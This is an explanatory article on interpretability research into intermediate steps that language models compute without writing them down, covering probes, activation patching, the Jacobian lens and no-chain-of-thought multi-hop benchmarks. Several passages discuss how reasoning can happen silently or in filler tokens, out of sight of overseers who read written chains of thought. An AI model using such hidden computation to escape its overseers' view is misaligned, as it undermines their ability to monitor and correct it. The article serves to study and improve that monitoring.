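# Intermediate steps inside language models: finding them and testing whether they drive the answer

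## What it means for a model to hold and use an unspoken step

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Some questions that a model can answer in a single word need a step in between. The answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is 8, and the obvious way to get it is to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. Similarly, "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" gives 21, then 42, then 49, and a model can print 49 without printing the other two. Both prompts come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in July 2026. An *intermediate* is a quantity or conclusion that the answer depends on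 but that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

A correct answer does not show whether the model used the intermediate step. Webs, spiders and the number eight often appear together in text, so a model could have learned to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8". To find out, researchers have to look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt, and then change them.

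Unspoken steps matter to anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to check its conduct. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the July paper, warns that overseers can usually read only what a model writes, and that much of its reasoning happens silently. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models processed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. With the filler, a reasoning-trained model called Kimi K2.5 went from 39% to 48% on questions that combine two recalled facts, and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. In problems that add two recalled numbers, the transcript showed only filler before the answer, but the first number was readable from the activations early in the filler, the second later on, and their sum just before the answer.

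### Two ways for a value to last

A language model works on *tokens*: words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the text so far it keeps one long vector, the *residual stream* at that position. In Gemma4-12B-it, the open model that Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied, this vector has 3,840 entries, and 48 layers work on it in turn. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

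*stream after the layer = stream before it + what attention brings in from other positions + what the layer computes at this position alone*

At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it uses the scores at the final position to choose the next token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again.

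Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, which the model compares with a key from every earlier position. The better the match, the more of that earlier position's value vector the current position receives. Because no position receives information from later ones, the keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, and the software stores them in an *attention cache* instead of recomputing them.

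An intermediate can persist in such a model in two ways. The first is from one layer to later layers within a single pass. For the model to compute 42 from 21, one layer has to write a trace of 21 into the residual stream and a later layer has to read it. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, the trace stays until a later layer cancels or obscures it. The fixed number of layers limits how many such steps a single pass can contain.

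The second way is to pass the result from one token to later ones. A model may compute "spider" while it processes the token "webs", and attention can then carry that result to the final token, "is". This can also happen while the model is generating text. Juan and colleagues found a number stored this way in a model that prints numbers digit by digit. Changing part of the activation just before the first digit left that digit unchanged and redirected the next one in 77.6% of cases.

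Attention can carry a value from one token position to later ones, but attention in a given layer reads only what earlier positions held at that same depth. If a value first forms in layer 30 at one token, later tokens can read it only from layer 31 onward. In a standard transformer, only the emitted token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. A model that writes "21" can therefore process it again from the first layer, while an unwritten 21 is available only to the layers after the one where it formed.

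### Decodable, persistent, used

Researchers who say that a model "computes" an intermediate step may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the intermediate can be decoded. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple model (often a linear classifier) trained to predict the intermediate from recorded activations. If the probe predicts the right animal on prompts it has not seen, the activations carry information about the animal. But activations also carry traces of the input. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed in a single token and found that every token varied this way, including an irrelevant number and a colour word, affected the activations at the last position of the prompt. A probe for 21 may therefore be computing the sum itself from traces of 4 and 17.

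Showing that a value persists requires reading it at a later layer or token, and also some reason to think the model carried it there instead of computing it again. One test is to alter the activation at the early place and check whether the readout at the later place changes. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) describes such a test on models that call software tools, where the value was which call depends on which earlier one. Across 80 pairs of cases that differed in one such dependency, a change at the earlier call shifted the probe's reading at a later position that the experimenters had not touched. This shows that the signal travelled, but the model's actual next call did not change in any of the pairs. The shift was tiny (about 0.008 on the probe's output), so it may have been too weak to change the model's decision.

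The third claim, and the one most people care about, is that later computation *uses* the intermediate. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) calls a quantity "computed" only if it plays a causal part in forming the answer. Decoding cannot establish this, as a toy network in the appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows. The network takes three numbers i, j and k, and its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, respectively. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is just the value of the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

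A second network with the same hidden units, but output weights of 1, 0 and 1, actually adds k to a stored i + j. The two networks have identical activations and give identical answers for every input, so a probe trained on one would score exactly the same on the other, however sophisticated the probe. An intervention can distinguish them. Both networks output 6 for (1, 2, 3). If we overwrite the first hidden unit with 9, the value it would hold for (4, 5, 6), the first network still outputs 6, but the second outputs 9 + 3 = 12. In networks this small, we could also see the difference in the weights. Doing that by hand is rarely practical in a network with billions of weights, where every layer reads from the same stream, so researchers overwrite activations instead. Anthropic's summary compares a value that is merely readable to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

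An intermediate step can be readable at a token where it does not affect the answer. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the country is the intermediate step. From layer 12 on, a simple readout at the prompt's last token identified the country correctly in 92–100% of cases. Yet replacing the entire residual stream at that token with the one from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's last token, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. Merin then swapped only the components of the activation that encode the country, using 1,038 cities whose country the model could identify. This changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs at the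 city's token and in none at the prompt's last token.

Most likely, the final token attends to the city's token late in the pass, above layer 20, and the information needed for the answer is copied over there. The country that a probe finds at the final token in lower layers is probably a by-product. A researcher who probed only the last token, as many such studies do, would have decoded the country very accurately from a place that contributes nothing to the answer. This result comes from one model and one sentence template, though, and other models may well do the lookup elsewhere.

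A model can also use an unspoken step for one task and not for another. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish for one of several tasks. The researchers read the activations with the Jacobian lens, a method that assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, and "Spanish" appeared in every task. They then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model now named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Eight passages gave much the same pattern.

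Continuing a Spanish text requires information about its language, so the model must also have had that information in some other form. A null result from an intervention therefore applies only to a particular set of directions, at particular layers and tokens, for a particular output. The model may still use the same fact elsewhere.

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the category of a seen object can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Such studies of people are mostly limited to finding correlations with behaviour, but an experimenter can rerun a language model on exactly the same input and change one thing.

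### Where the interventions came from

Researchers had begun to alter activations by 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted the hidden states of a recurrent network and observed the effect on its handling of subject–verb agreement. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made the practice systematic by borrowing a method from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues gave a neuron or an attention head the role of the aspirin, as a mediator between the model's input and its output.

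The study examined gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through one component, the researchers kept the sentence about the nurse and set only that component to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. The resulting change in the ratio is the *indirect effect*. The *direct effect* is the change that results from replacing the word while holding the component at its old value. On one set of sentences in the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. Later work calls the first operation *activation patching*. The experimenter takes activations from one run, the *donor run*, and puts them into another, the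 *base run*.

An indirect effect measures how much a component matters, but not what it represents. Geiger and colleagues turned the operation into a test of content. They first wrote down a hypothesis as a small causal model, for instance "add x and y, then add z". They then searched the network for a place that might hold x + y and performed an *interchange intervention*, running the network on (1, 2, 3) but replacing the activation at that place with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the place holds the sum of the first two numbers and the rest of the network uses it as such, the output has to be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis, even if it differs from the original 6. This prediction is much harder to satisfy by accident than "the output will change".

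They tried this on BERT, a transformer that they had trained to classify the logical relation between two sentences containing many words like "every", "no" and "not every". They hypothesized that BERT first computes the relation between matching phrases and then combines the results. For each hypothesized step, they took 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had classified correctly and ran all million ordered combinations of base and donor. The predictions did not always hold, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every exchange gave the predicted result. They found a substantial group for almost every step. They also trained probes on the same activations. For the relation between the two object phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location they tried, but the interventions succeeded at only a few.

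*Causal Abstraction* (2023) later developed the idea into a general theory. It extends interchange interventions to variables that a network spreads over many neurons. It also measures how closely a network matches a hypothesis by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

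## Designing a task that shows whether the middle step is used

An interchange intervention is good evidence only if the hypothesis predicts a particular answer in advance, which depends on the choice of prompts. With a badly chosen pair, the predicted answer is the same for a model that uses the middle step and one that does not, however carefully the experimenter handles the activations.

### Writing the hypothesis as a graph

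The prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" contains four numbers; call them a, b, c and d. One hypothesis is that the model adds up the bracket, doubles the result and then adds 7. Written as a causal graph, it has three computed quantities:

*s = a + b*

*p = s × c*

*answer = p + d*

In such a graph, an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever depends on it directly. Here a and b have arrows only to s, and this claim can be tested. If the first two numbers affect the answer only through s, then setting s to 25 while the prompt still contains 4 + 17 should make the model answer 25 * 2 + 7 = 57.

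A model could also reach 49 by multiplying out the bracket: 4 * 2 = 8, 17 * 2 = 34, and 8 + 34 + 7 = 49. This second graph never contains the sum 21, yet it gives the right answer to every problem of this form. Correct answers therefore can't show which graph the model uses, but only the first graph predicts that changing s from 21 to 25 will produce 57.

Researchers should write down the number they predict for each pair of prompts before they intervene. A 48-layer model processing a dozen-token prompt has over 500 places to alter, and altering some of them will probably change the answer to a number that researchers could explain after the fact. It helps to choose the layers and tokens using one batch of problems and to report results only from another.

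### A donor that separates three outcomes

Suppose the base is (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 = 49 and the donor is (8 + 17) * 3 + 1 = 76, where the bracket equals 25. The experimenter copies only the part of the donor's activations thought to encode the bracket's value into the base run (a later section explains how), then reads the model's answer.

If the model outputs 57, it took 25 from the donor and then applied the base problem's "times 2, plus 7", as the hypothesis predicts. If it outputs 76, the swap carried over the donor's answer, or enough of the donor's computation to reproduce it. That can easily happen in late layers, where the activation at the last token already encodes the number the model is about to print. Swapping that activation shows where the answer is encoded, but not how the model computed it. If the model still outputs 49, the altered part had no effect on the answer, at least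 at that layer and token.

The two possible results, 57 and 76, differ only because the donor has a different multiplier and a different last number. If the donor were (8 + 17) * 2 + 7, its own answer would also be 57, so the model would output 57 whether it had used the 25 or received the finished answer.

In Merin's replacement of the whole activation at the city's name, described earlier, the answer to both prompts was a capital, so the result alone cannot show whether the swap transferred the country or the capital itself. A donor prompt with a different kind of answer would distinguish the two. For example, the base prompt could be about the capital of the country where Lyon lies, and the donor prompt about the currency of the country where Osaka lies. "Tokyo" would then mean that the swap transferred only the country, "yen" that it also transferred the donor's answer, and "Paris" that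 it had no effect.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, took a related precaution with a small transformer they had trained on invented facts. They replaced the model's representation of a middle entity with one of the same entity from another prompt, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Because a copy of the answer could already exist at a later token, they also replaced the second relation with that from another query, whose answer was different. The model could then give the original answer only by working it out from the inserted entity.

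The arithmetic pair has its own weakness, because base and donor share the number 17. A swap that replaced only the first number, changing 4 to 8, would also give 57. This is plausible because activations carry traces of the inputs. The donor (12 + 13) * 3 + 1 avoids the problem. Its bracket also comes to 25, but neither of its first two numbers appears in the base.

| What the swap moves into (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 | Donor (8 + 17) * 2 + 7 | Donor (8 + 17) * 3 + 1 | Donor (12 + 13) * 3 + 1 |
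|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| The bracket's value, 25 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| The donor's answer | 57 | 76 | 76 |
| The first number only | 57 | 57 | 65 |
| The second number only | 49 | 49 | 41 |

The swap might carry over both of the donor's first two numbers instead of their sum, and the model could then add them and get 57 again. No choice of numbers prevents this, so ruling it out requires separate evidence that the altered directions encode the sum and not the two numbers.

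Other answers are worth recording too. With either of the last two donors, 82 would suggest that the donor's product was carried over (75 + 7), and 51 would suggest that the donor's final 1 was carried over along with the 25. Because 49, 57 and 76 start with different digits, the first digit is enough to tell them apart in a model that prints one digit at a time.

### Which problems to keep

A swap can be informative only if the model solves the problem through the middle step without writing that step down. Researchers cannot know beforehand which problems meet this condition, but they can discard many that clearly do not.

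The model has to know each step separately. A *two-hop question* chains two facts through an entity that the question does not name, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" If the model cannot name the label, we cannot tell from a wrong answer whether it can combine facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, put 1,500 such questions to each of 19 models and counted only those for which the model had answered both single questions correctly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, checked this across a whole dataset instead of question by question. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when allowed to reason in writing, so missing knowledge could explain few of its failures when it answered without written reasoning.

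For a swap, the model must also answer the whole problem correctly in both the base and the donor run. Otherwise the base run may have no 21 to replace, or the donor run may have no 25 to replace it with. Because of this filter, if a model solves a fifth of the problems, the swap results cover only that fifth, which may well be the easiest or most practiced problems.

The model must not write out its reasoning, because later tokens could then draw on the written 21, which would weaken the effect of the swap. With older models, an instruction is usually enough. Balesni and colleagues asked for "a single noun phrase, without any reasoning", and left out reasoning models because users cannot always suppress their chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt began the model's reply for it, capped the reply at 20 tokens and marked any response that included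 reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, and Greenblatt put the chance that this had significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10%.

Guessing from surface associations is harder to exclude. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born should identify the year as 1984 and then the host as the United States, but it could also answer "United States" because Johansson is American. To catch such shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues followed an earlier study and also asked each question without the starting entity or without the first relation. They discarded a question if a model still answered it correctly. A question about who founded The Centurians' record label, for instance, would be dropped if a model named the label's founder when asked only who founded The Centurians.

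Greenblatt tried to write questions that models couldn't answer by a shortcut. A typical question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Texts rarely connect technetium with the winner for 1943, and each template has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president", because models have seen that phrase next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that it is practically another name for him, which leaves no first step to work out.

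Deleting part of a question does not reveal whether a model has memorised the whole question with its answer. According to Balesni and colleagues, earlier work had found that memorisation could explain much, though not all, of the success on real-world two-hop questions, but nobody can reliably search a training corpus of that size for every phrasing. One remedy is to build the questions from invented facts. In arithmetic, it is easier to avoid memorised answers, because experimenters can draw the numbers at random from a wide range. They can also record how often the unaltered model gives 57 by mistake on the base problem. A swap has to produce 57 more often than that to count as evidence that the model uses the middle step.

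### How much models manage without writing

Balesni and colleagues at first found no silent reasoning when they tested models on invented facts. They took four models, the largest being GPT-4o, and trained them further on facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the models also saw the two-hop question and its answer during training, so that they could learn to combine two facts. The other 243 served as the test. The models learned the single facts and could chain them in writing, but they scored at chance when asked directly for answers such as the city where Russ's spouse was born.

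Two attempts to help one of the four, Llama 3 8B, made no difference. One forced it to store the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second, because a single forward pass can only use them in that order. The other added a training signal to make the middle person's name readable in layer 10. But the model did combine invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

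The model also succeeded when only the first fact was invented. In 17 further datasets, a fictional person was linked to something real, such as a favourite programming language, and the model had to answer a question about it, such as who created the language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly, and could have answered at most about 65%, because it didn't know the rest of the real facts. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of silent two-hop reasoning. That seems right for the programming languages, but a few other questions may give away the middle step. In one example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and her surname alone points to that country.

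They had no explanation for why one real fact should help, but results from Zhang and colleagues' small transformer suggest one. The model recalled all its single facts almost perfectly, but it could use a fact as the second step of a new chain only if that fact had been the second step of some chain in training. Whether the first fact had ever been part of a chain mattered much less. Unlike newly invented facts, real facts about programming languages have probably been the second step of a chain many times in ordinary text.

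Newer models do far better than older ones on multi-step questions about facts learned in their original training. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right and 3.9% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. When the prompt ended with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300), Opus 4 rose to 31% and 7%, and Gemini to 60% and 34%. Filler gives a model more token positions to work at but no more layers. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The percentages depend heavily on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 got 52% of two-step questions right instead of 31%, while Gemini's score fell slightly.

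Steps that a model must take in sequence are harder than steps it can take in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly all 128 times when Greenblatt asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Over a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When Greenblatt asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds one well-known lookup, Opus 4.5 dropped to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. So an experimenter who wants to swap intermediates in a long chain will find few problems that pass the filters, at least in models of that generation.

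The newest scores are much higher. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier model GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tasks, which the models answered without written reasoning. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 solved 39% and Astra solved 77%, with 500 tokens of filler adding another 12 points. Both models got 100% on plain arithmetic. On a task of chained lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, even on chains of ten.

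Chaining facts looked up in the prompt may not be the same as chaining facts recalled from memory, though. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 also did three steps perfectly, and it did four steps correctly more than 75% of the time. The two OpenAI models were also not tested under exactly the same conditions, because Astra received a different system prompt that told it to give the answer as its first token.

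The same post converts these scores into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. It estimates that Astra's horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra solved so many of the tasks that the fitted curve gave 2.5 hours, a figure the post considers uninformative. The 15-to-40-minute estimate comes from adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. That assumption is plausible, since Astra solved only 15% of the set's KenKen number puzzles, but it makes the estimate a rough guess.

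*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), a less systematic test, also found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-step questions. Hidden written reasoning is unlikely, because OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens and Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong. According to the post, Astra may skip some steps in a chain, though probably not in most of the questions. To settle this, researchers would have to swap activations inside Astra, which outsiders can't access.

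## Reading an unspoken step out of the activations

Before researchers can swap a middle step, they have to find where the model holds it. The model produces a vector of several thousand numbers for each token at each layer, and nobody can recognise "spider" by looking at one. A readout method turns the vector into something a person can interpret. Some methods require the researcher to name the step in advance, some assume that the middle layers encode words much as the last layer does, and others use a trained model to interpret the vector.

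### Probes

From the activation h, a linear probe scores each candidate c with weights learned from labelled examples, and picks the highest:

*score of c = w_c · h + b_c*

The direction for an intermediate step can also be computed from averages alone. For some experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers took the mean activation over prompts that implied the same intermediate, such as China, and subtracted the mean over all intermediates. The prompts hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it. If they had all mentioned the Great Wall and asked for the capital, the direction would also have contained traces of "wall" and "Beijing".

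A hit means that the activation distinguishes China from the other candidates, but this can happen even if the model never uses the difference, as the toy network showed. A probe can also only choose among the labels it was trained on, so a classifier trained on countries will output a country for every activation, even if the model is working out a year.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A *lens* scores every token in the vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to list candidates. The oldest, the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It rescales the activation as the model would at the end (norm), multiplies it by the model's output matrix W_U, and converts the scores into probabilities (softmax):

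*logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))*

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, applies this to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the lens gives generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

A hit means that the model would tend to output the word if the remaining layers added nothing. This is a reasonable approximation near the final layer, because each layer only adds to the stream, but it gets worse in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises tests by Belrose and colleagues, who found the logit lens biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers, and useless on the BLOOM and OPT model families.

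Belrose and colleagues' remedy was the *tuned lens*. It adds a trained matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer l:

*tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))*

Training adjusts A_l and b_l until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is the wrong target for finding intermediate steps. Anthropic's researchers tried the lens on a prompt whose unspoken step was Mars and whose answer was "red", and it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward. By then the activation probably contains cues that the question is about a colour and involves Mars, and a map trained to predict the output can combine those cues into "red" before the model does. Ranking "Mars" first would count as an error in training, because the model is not about to print "Mars". The researchers also found that the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens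 in the earliest layers almost entirely because of the constant b_l, which is the same for every input.

### Descriptions in words, and learned dictionaries

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) is a framework that uses the model itself to put an activation into words. The experimenter copies the activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. For example, the prompt could be a list in which every word appears twice, with the activation in place of the last word, so that the model continues by naming it. This can produce whole phrases. But it relies on the model treating the inserted vector like an ordinary word, and the second run can add information through its own computation. If the activation encodes only "animal that spins webs", the second run may infer "spider" from it. Other methods train a separate model to describe activations or answer questions about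 them. Anthropic's researchers consider all of these methods more expressive than a lens, but think they need more computation and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activation.

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …, with nearly all the a's equal to zero*

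A feature dictionary needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. Detecting a "spider" feature then means that a direction typically active on text about spiders is active now. The dictionary can contain concepts that have no one-word name or that the model would never mention. It can also lack the concept the researcher needs, and training it takes a lot of compute.

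*Attribution graphs* add arrows between features. For a single prompt, they use a linear approximation to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. *J-Space* recounts that an earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to trace multi-step reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among these readouts, only attribution graphs suggest a route from the spider to the 8, but the route applies to one prompt and remains an estimate until someone tests it by intervening on the activations.

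### How the Jacobian lens works

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, estimates what a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the activation at layer l and token t. The remaining layers pass the change on, and attention also carries it to later tokens. At each token t′ from t onward, the final residual stream changes by approximately

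*change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ*

The expression in brackets is the *Jacobian*, a square table of slopes. The number in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final stream per unit change in entry j of the earlier one. Gemma4-12B-it, the larger model mentioned earlier, has a residual stream with 3,840 entries, so its table has about 14.7 million numbers. Multiplying the change in the final stream by W_U gives the change in every token's score.

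A single Jacobian applies only to one prompt and one pair of tokens. Anthropic's researchers averaged over all starting tokens, all tokens from there onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which they drew from text resembling training data:

*J_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t)*

This leaves one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it:

*lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))*

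If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The researchers usually targeted the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens. Each row of W_U J_l is a direction for one token, called its *J-lens vector*. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a token's score is the inner product of the activation with its J-lens vector, up to a scaling factor that all tokens share. We can therefore also follow the single word "spider" across layers, as with a probe, but without training one.

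Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a direction represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. Strengthening a direction that encodes "spider" makes "8" more likely in a question about legs and "flies" more likely in a question about diet. These uses vary from prompt to prompt, so each contributes little to the average. But in many different contexts, strengthening the direction also makes the model somewhat more likely to write "spider" at some point, so that effect remains in the average. If it raised the score of "spider" by 1 in 30 of 100 prompts, and that of "8" by 1 in only two, the average effect would be 0.30 on "spider" and 0.02 on "8". The Jacobian from the legs prompt alone might mostly show "8". The J-lens will therefore tend to miss quantities that the model uses but rarely puts into words.

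On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens for Gemma 3 4B gives "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24. In later layers, "legs" and "claws" rank above it. The logit lens first shows the spider several layers later than the J-lens does.

Averaging slopes doesn't guarantee a causal readout, however. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the case where activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the later states f(h) are a smooth function of the activation alone. A theorem by the statistician Charles Stein then gives

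*average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹*

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression, which gives the best linear prediction of the model's later states from its present one. In this idealised case, the J-lens would be just as correlational as the tuned lens. In practice the two differ because real activations are not Gaussian and the output also depends on the rest of the prompt. A regression credits an activation with the effects of anything that usually accompanies it, while a Jacobian holds everything else fixed. The J-lens also averages over all later tokens, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match only the next one.

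Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt where the intermediate step was a known single word. They counted how often each lens ranked that word near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and larger on arithmetic, planned rhymes and translation. The tuned lens did worst, and it almost never ranked the word near the top when the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

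*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similarly modest advantage for the J-lens in Minerva-7B, in a search for prompts where the model held the right answer without giving it. With a cutoff of rank 10, the J-lens identified 25 such prompts and the logit lens 21. In the four that the logit lens missed, the right token ranked 8 or 9 with the J-lens and between 17 and 21 with the logit lens, so part of the gap depends on the choice of cutoff.

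### How much the J-space holds

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could be combined to reconstruct practically any activation in many different ways. Anthropic's researchers therefore defined the *J-space* as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum.

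*J-Space* measured how many vectors are active at once by adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median count was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers. After subtracting what random directions explained, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of the variation between activations lies elsewhere, for example in grammar and bookkeeping. As *J-Space* points out, the 10% figure does not mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions.

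The 25 active vectors also represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because some are associations of the same word. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 in at least one layer, and only one or two in any single layer. If a problem needs several unrelated intermediates at the same token, the lens may well show only some of them.

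The useful readouts lie between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The researchers set these limits using several statistics. At the lower limit, for instance, the top word begins to persist from one token to the next, and near the upper limit the lens switches to showing the word the model is about to output.

It's less clear why the early layers look empty. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at 38%. The researchers replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of the vectors for two countries, then varied the blend. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% on, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold, and they could measure this without the J-lens.

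But on Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens's approximation errors grow with the number of layers between the activation and the target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports the same problem in Huginn, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. The number of readable concepts appeared to keep rising with depth only because the layers being read were at different distances from the target layer. With that distance held constant, the number levelled off after the first few repetitions. An empty J-lens readout in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet formed the intermediate step.

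### What the J-lens misses, and what it gets wrong

The most obvious limitation of the J-lens is that it only has directions for single tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", which a reader has to recognise, and a model that writes numbers digit by digit has no token for 21, so the lens has no direction for it.

Anthropic's researchers tried to fill this gap with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that led up to the word without using it, and averaged the model's activations at the end of the passages. They corrected these averages for what all the words had in common and for correlations between directions, which gave one direction per word, however many tokens the word had. The template lens found intermediates of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template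 lens sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does, and finding each word's direction took a few hundred runs of the model.

A signal can also lie entirely outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic task in which Llama-3.1-8B was shown a value it could adopt or not. The experimenters swapped parts of the activation between runs that adopted the value and runs that did not. The model still adopted the value 45–47% of the time when they swapped only the J-space component, but never when they swapped only the remainder or the whole activation. The lens readout at that position consisted of words like "but" and "incorrectly", so anyone relying on it would have missed the part of the activation that determined whether the model adopted the value.

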